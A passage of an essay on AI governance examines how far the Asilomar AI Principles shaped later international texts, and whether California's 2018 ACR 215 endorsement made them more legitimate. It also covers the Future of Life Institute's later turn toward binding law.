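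The 2024 revision moved slightly closer to Asilomar's concerns. Governments added that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or shows "undesired behaviour". In 2023 they had also changed the definition of an AI system, partly to recognise that some systems continue to evolve after deployment. The 2024 clause is related to Asilomar's Principle 22, which calls for "strict safety and control measures", but it applies to any faulty system, even a simple one. The explanation of the changes refers to generative AI and policy developments since 2019. The revised text still contains nothing about self-improvement or superintelligence.

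### European and British readers in 2018

The closest echo of the Principles is in a document from the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, an independent panel that advises the European Commission. Its *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* (2018), published more than a year before the OECD text, calls the FLI project that produced the Principles "one of the leading initiatives" for responsible AI and cites the web page that carried them. The panel then proposes nine principles of its own. Under autonomy, it writes that AI systems must respect people's ability to choose "whether, when and how to delegate decisions and actions to them".

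Under Principle 16, people choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". The two phrases have the same construction and most of the same words, and the panel clearly had access to the Asilomar list. It gave the EU treaties and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights as the basis for its principles, but neither is an obvious source for this sentence. The panel probably adapted it from Asilomar. This is an inference from wording, but it is far stronger than any available for the OECD text.

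The OECD's table of guidelines also listed the European statement, so OECD drafters could have encountered the idea of delegation in at least two places. They chose "human determination" instead. If the Asilomar phrase did reach an official European body, it apparently did not spread beyond it.

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies complimented the Principles but also noted that their signatories were "predominantly scientists, AI researchers and industry". On the following page it warned that a debate dominated by certain regions, disciplines, demographics or companies could exclude wider interests, and it called for broad public deliberation. The panel therefore treated the Principles as one contribution to a process that Europe still needed to hold, though its warning did not single out FLI.

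A month later, in April 2018, a House of Lords committee published *AI in the UK*, which proposed a national code of ethics for AI. In the passage leading up to the proposal, the committee reviews existing efforts by IBM, the software firm Sage, DeepMind, the Partnership on AI, IEEE and several British bodies, but does not include the Asilomar Principles.

The committee suggested five principles. The first was that people should develop AI "for the common good and benefit of humanity". "Common Good" is also the title of Principle 23, but that principle is about superintelligence, while the Lords were writing about AI in general. The phrase is too ordinary to indicate a source. The committee's last principle, that AI should never have the autonomous power to "hurt, destroy or deceive" people, goes beyond anything in the Asilomar list.

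The Lords did discuss an AI arms race. They cited a warning from researchers they had visited at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence that countries might neglect safety and ethics in the hurry to develop better AI. This is closer to Principle 5, which asks development teams to cooperate and avoid cutting corners on safety, than to Principle 18 on weapons. Ideas found in the Principles could also reach legislators through conversations with experts, without anyone consulting the list.

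### International texts after 2019

The G20, a group of major economies that includes China, India and Russia, took up the OECD's work within weeks. In their June 2019 statement on trade and the digital economy, G20 ministers committed to a human-centred approach guided by principles "drawn from the OECD Recommendation on AI", which they attached as a non-binding annex. Such documented use is missing between Asilomar and the OECD. Any Asilomar influence on the G20 would have had to come through the OECD text, and so would be at least as doubtful as Asilomar's influence on the OECD.

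The OECD says that the European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations now use its definition of an AI system and its lifecycle in their laws or guidance. Such a definition is useful to legislators and easy to trace from one text to another, but the Asilomar Principles contain nothing similar.

UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, had also sent an official to AIGO. Its 2021 *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* contains a principle headed "Human oversight and determination". The heading combines terms from the European guidelines and the 2019 OECD text, with no visible influence from Principle 16.

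Catastrophic risk became more prominent in intergovernmental language in November 2023, when 28 countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. The declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models, which is closer in subject to Principle 21 than anything in the OECD text. By then, however, the heads of leading AI companies had signed the statement on extinction, and the British government had made such risks the theme of the summit. In 2017 only a few organisations would have been likely sources for such a warning, but by late 2023 there were many, so the similarity is weak evidence that the Principles influenced the declaration.

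## Whether official endorsement made the Principles more legitimate

The Principles left few traces in later laws and international texts, but California's vote could still have changed their standing. Before August 2018, they were a private organisation's list, supported by the people who had signed it. Afterwards, FLI could say that an elected legislature supported them too.

### What FLI claimed

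On 31 August 2018, the day after the Senate vote, the Future of Life Institute announced that "the State of California unanimously adopted legislation" in support of the Principles. The word "unanimously" is fair, but the Legislature acted without the governor, and its resolution did not create a law.

FLI also called the Principles "the most widely adopted effort of their kind", but it did not compare them with other lists. As evidence, it cited signatures from research leaders at companies such as Google DeepMind and OpenAI, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, and "more than 3,800 other AI researchers and experts". Signing the Principles is a weaker act than adopting them as an organisation. Anyone could sign online, and an earlier FLI count showed that most signers came from outside the field.

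FLI wrote that with the Senate vote, the Legislature had joined "that list" of endorsers. This was more accurate than the claim about the whole state, but the less accurate version was still in use in 2025, when the Senate Judiciary Committee wrote in its analysis of AB 316 that ACR 215 "added the State of California to that list". The passage in the analysis mentions no list of endorsers. Staff probably adapted the phrase from FLI's announcement or from something based on it, which would mean that the Legislature was describing its own act in an advocacy group's words.

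FLI admitted that the Principles were not enforceable, so its main claim was about their standing. Jessica Cussins, its AI policy lead, said California's official support "helps establish a framework of shared values" among policymakers, researchers and others. FLI invited other governments to follow.

### What an endorsement could add

The law professor Gilad Abiri defines legitimacy as a widespread belief, among the people subject to a power, that those who hold it exercise it rightfully. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) distinguishes this belief from how well the power works. For example, social media companies gave far more people a way to speak in public, but the public still disputed the companies' right to set the rules.

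Legitimacy in this sense is easy to confuse with expertise, fair procedure and good results. Expertise depends on whether the authors understood AI. A procedure is fair if it gives the people affected a chance to shape the decision. The results would be good if the Principles made AI safer or helped more people benefit from it.

ACR 215 could make the Principles more legitimate by adding a second procedure, a public vote by elected legislators, which might give Californians a reason to regard the Principles as partly their own. It could not add to the drafters' expertise, because legislators contributed none of the principles, and it could not directly produce good results, because it required nothing of anyone. The 2018 vote also could not make the 2017 drafting any fairer.

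### The case for a gain

Elected members of both parties approved a resolution that prints all 23 principles in full. In the Assembly privacy committee, seven Democrats and three Republicans voted for it, according to LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2018), and nobody voted against it there or later. Californians who disliked the decision could vote against these members at the next election, but they had no such power over the participants at Asilomar.

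The longer-term principles make the vote more impressive. In 2018 most published lists of AI principles did not cover superintelligence, and a cautious legislature could have endorsed only the 18 principles on research and ethics. California's legislators also endorsed the last five. They treated catastrophic risk from AI as a proper subject for public policy almost five years before the heads of leading AI companies signed the statement on extinction risk.

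The resolution also fit Principle 3, which calls for exchange between researchers and policy-makers. Kumar (2018), in *FLI August, 2018 Newsletter*, reports that Cussins testified for FLI at a State Senate committee hearing that month, most likely the Judiciary Committee's half-hour discussion of ACR 215. FLI, speaking for the drafters, had to explain their work in public to senators who could have rejected it.

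Invited specialists wrote the Principles, and elected representatives approved them. This division of labour has some support in theory. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) distinguishes "epistocratic" ways of choosing values for AI, which rely on philosophical theories or experts in ethics, from democratic ones. It also describes mixed approaches, in which experts handle some steps and the public handles others.

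### A finished text from a narrow group

The Legislature endorsed the Principles only after they had been drafted. In *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics*, Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues (2019) remark that the participants in the Asilomar process "appeared to come mainly from academia and industry". They end their survey with questions about AI ethics in general: whether civil society groups are really heard, whether governments consult the public enough, and whether the whole exercise is technocratic. Yet they also cite the Principles as their source for the key demands of AI ethics, which suggests that a list can become a standard reference among specialists even if few people wrote it.

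*Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) gives the fullest criticism of the process, comparing it with the 1975 Asilomar meeting on biotechnology. At a follow-up meeting in 2000, scientists, ethicists, lawyers and officials concluded that the original model no longer suited genetics, partly because commercial interests had created conflicts of interest. Paul Berg, the biochemist who organised the early meetings, later warned that self-governance would come "too late" once company scientists dominated a field. By 2017, companies already employed many leading AI researchers. Blue and Hogan add that the public had no chance to shape the agenda, and that prominent critics such as Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini were absent.

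Blue and Hogan overstate their case in places. For instance, they write that much of the conference centred on ways to circumvent regulation, but the session on law that they quote was about how to update legal systems and treaties. Their point about participation doesn't depend on that claim.

A defender of ACR 215 can reply that the Legislature brought in the people who had been missing, through their representatives. But the representatives could do little except accept the list, reject it, or leave some principles out. They could hardly have added one, on bias for example, because the list belonged to FLI.

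A 2023 experiment suggests that earlier public involvement would have mattered. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans to contribute principles for an AI model. The public's list overlapped with the company's by only about half, and it put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. Those lists dealt with how a single company's model should behave, so the result applies only loosely to the Asilomar Principles, but it is a reason to doubt that a wider group would have written the same 23.

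The Legislature approved the Principles after little more than an hour of discussion. Drafting such a resolution can also take very little effort. According to the California State Assembly (2023), ChatGPT generated SCR 17, the resolution on the White House's blueprint that the Legislature later adopted. Legislatures often approve texts that others have negotiated, such as compacts between states, and those approvals carry weight. But a compact binds the state, which gives members a reason to read it closely and opponents a reason to turn up, whereas ACR 215 was not binding and gave them no such reason.

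### Why agreement came so easily

Low stakes only partly explain the unanimous vote. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argues that lists of principles win agreement by using concepts such as fairness and dignity, which people interpret in conflicting ways according to their political beliefs. The conflict appears only when someone has to turn a principle into a rule. Principle 15, for example, calls for the prosperity created by AI to be "shared broadly". One legislator could read that as a case for taxing technology companies and another as a case for leaving them alone to create jobs, and both could vote yes.

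It is reasonable to reply that negotiations often begin with vague agreement, and Kiley had presented the resolution as the start of a dialogue. But even a careful vote could have achieved only so much. As Mittelstadt points out, agreement on a principle does not justify the specific rules that people later derive from it, because each step involves new choices. When the Little Hoover Commission used the principle of shared prosperity to argue for apprenticeships, for example, it still had to show that apprenticeships were a good idea.

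### Endorsements that rest on each other

The Legislature's stated reasons relied heavily on other people's approval. The resolution's last recital cites the AI researchers who had endorsed the Principles, along with "leaders in government, industry, and academia from across the globe". Kiley made the same appeal when he listed famous signatories for Nick-Kearney. The day after the Senate vote, FLI listed the Legislature with those signatories as another endorser. A reader of that list would naturally count the researchers' and the Legislature's endorsements as two separate judgements, although the legislators had relied largely on the researchers' judgement.

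The signatories were also later described as having stronger credentials. FLI's page divides them into AI and robotics researchers and "others". In 2023, the Assembly privacy committee's summary of ACR 96 described the others as "almost 4,000 leaders in government, industry, and academia". Three months before that resolution, FLI's open letter calling for a pause in AI training had cited the Principles as "widely-endorsed", as Blue and Hogan point out.

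Legislators routinely rely on specialists, and usually they should. Unlike a signature, a vote is a decision by people with the authority to make it, and they keep that authority even when they adopt someone else's opinion. This is a good answer to the charge that the vote was worthless. But because this defense accepts that legislators relied on specialists, their endorsement adds almost nothing to the evidence that the Principles are wise.

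### People outside California

The Principles address AI developers everywhere, but California's legislators could consent only on behalf of Californians. Under Principle 23, superintelligence should benefit all humanity "rather than one state or organization". Lists of AI principles already came mostly from rich countries. *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) found 84 such documents, including FLI's. The United States and Britain had produced more than a third of them, and no African or South American country had issued its own. California's resolution added support from another American institution, so it did not widen the range of countries represented.

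California's legislature did not claim to speak for the world when it endorsed the Principles, and asking other governments to endorse them too was a sensible way for FLI to address that limit. Abiri argues that a single global settlement rarely wins recognition in every country, so approval may have to come from one political community at a time. California was a good place to start because several of the companies whose researchers had signed the Principles were based there.

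### Whether principles replaced action

Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, calls such statements "abstract and toothless" and warns of "ethics-washing", in which companies use the language of ethics to deflect criticism and resist regulation without changing what they do. Mittelstadt also thinks companies' declarations give policymakers a reason not to regulate.

Events in California give this worry little support. Members introduced several AI bills within a year of the resolution, and when committee staff later cited ACR 215, it was to introduce or support new measures. The criticism applies better to what the Legislature left out. Mittelstadt compares AI development with medicine and finds that AI development lacks, among other things, legal and professional means of holding people to account. The Legislature, unlike the participants at Asilomar, could have created such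 means, but it did not try to in ACR 215.

Defenders of soft law answer that shared principles build expectations within a profession, so that binding rules later meet less resistance. Some scholars also resist a simple choice between ethics and law. In *Technology Ethics in Action*, the editors Green and Pham (2021) describe Elettra Bietti's search for a middle ground between ethics-washing and "ethics-bashing", and Salomé Viljoen's argument that people fight over law just as they fight over ethics, so turning to law does not settle who decides.

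If soft law is preparation for firmer measures, ACR 215 should be judged by whether it led to any. AB 594 was the clearest opportunity, but legislators removed the Principles from that bill.

### How much legitimacy the resolution supplied

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) offers a scale for rating AI governance arrangements as strong, adequate, strained or failing. A strong rating for legitimacy requires a deliberative legislative process and public reasons for the decision. An arrangement is strained if its public reasoning has significant gaps or if it hands decisions to undemocratic bodies. ACR 215 best fits the strained rating, because a legislature voted but gave few reasons and took its text from a private group.

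The Principles do worse on accountability, which requires information, debate and judgement, followed by consequences. Nobody has to report on whether they follow the Principles, and those who don't follow them face no consequences, so the Principles would get a failing rating. But the scale works best for bodies that exercise power over people. The Principles carry no such power, so their low ratings matter less than a regulator's would.

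Abiri's distinction between thin and thick legality helps explain what was missing. Thin legality is the outward form of law, such as published rules and regular procedures. Thick legality also requires a political community to write the rules, give reasons for them and hear challenges. Thin legality has some effect on its own. Abiri cites research by Fu, Xu and Zhang, who found that legality made policies seem more legitimate to people in China, even for online censorship, although signs of fair treatment had a larger effect.

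ACR 215 gave the Principles some of the outward form of legislation, including a number, a filing date and a recorded vote. Abiri would also want public institutions to have the power to revise the rules, through scheduled amendments and a duty to respond to petitions. California set up no such process, and FLI still publishes the same 23 principles.

Legitimacy in Abiri's sense is a belief, so even a small gain depended on people knowing about the vote. Few Californians are likely to have noticed the resolution, since it imposed no requirements. Legislators, their staff and AI policy specialists were the most likely to know about it, and it probably made long-term AI risk a more respectable subject among them. That benefited the subject more than the 23 principles themselves, and it gave developers no new reason to follow them.

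### FLI's turn to binding law

The Future of Life Institute came to want much more than expressions of support. In the autumn of 2025 it published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to last until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be developed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

Principle 23 accepted superintelligence as long as it served widely shared ideals, but did not say who would decide whether it did. The 2025 statement calls for both expert agreement and public consent. FLI still collected signatures for it, and its page has listed more than 106,000, about 18 times as many as for the Principles.

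The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also began to present evidence about public opinion. In October 2025 it reported that three-quarters of American adults wanted strong regulation of AI development, and preferred oversight like that of medicines to industry "self-regulation". Some caution is warranted because FLI is an advocacy group, but it had offered no comparable evidence for the Principles in 2018.

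In February 2026 FLI asked for legislation directly. The US Department of Defense had demanded to use Anthropic's AI models for all lawful purposes, and the company had refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, responded that people's safety and rights "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy". He wanted lawmakers to "codify these overwhelmingly popular red lines into law".

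California's legislators had endorsed principles on both subjects in 2018, autonomous weapons (Principle 18) and personal data and liberty (Principle 13), but neither principle gave anyone a rule to enforce. In Abiri's account of the dispute, only the terms of Anthropic's contract constrained the military.
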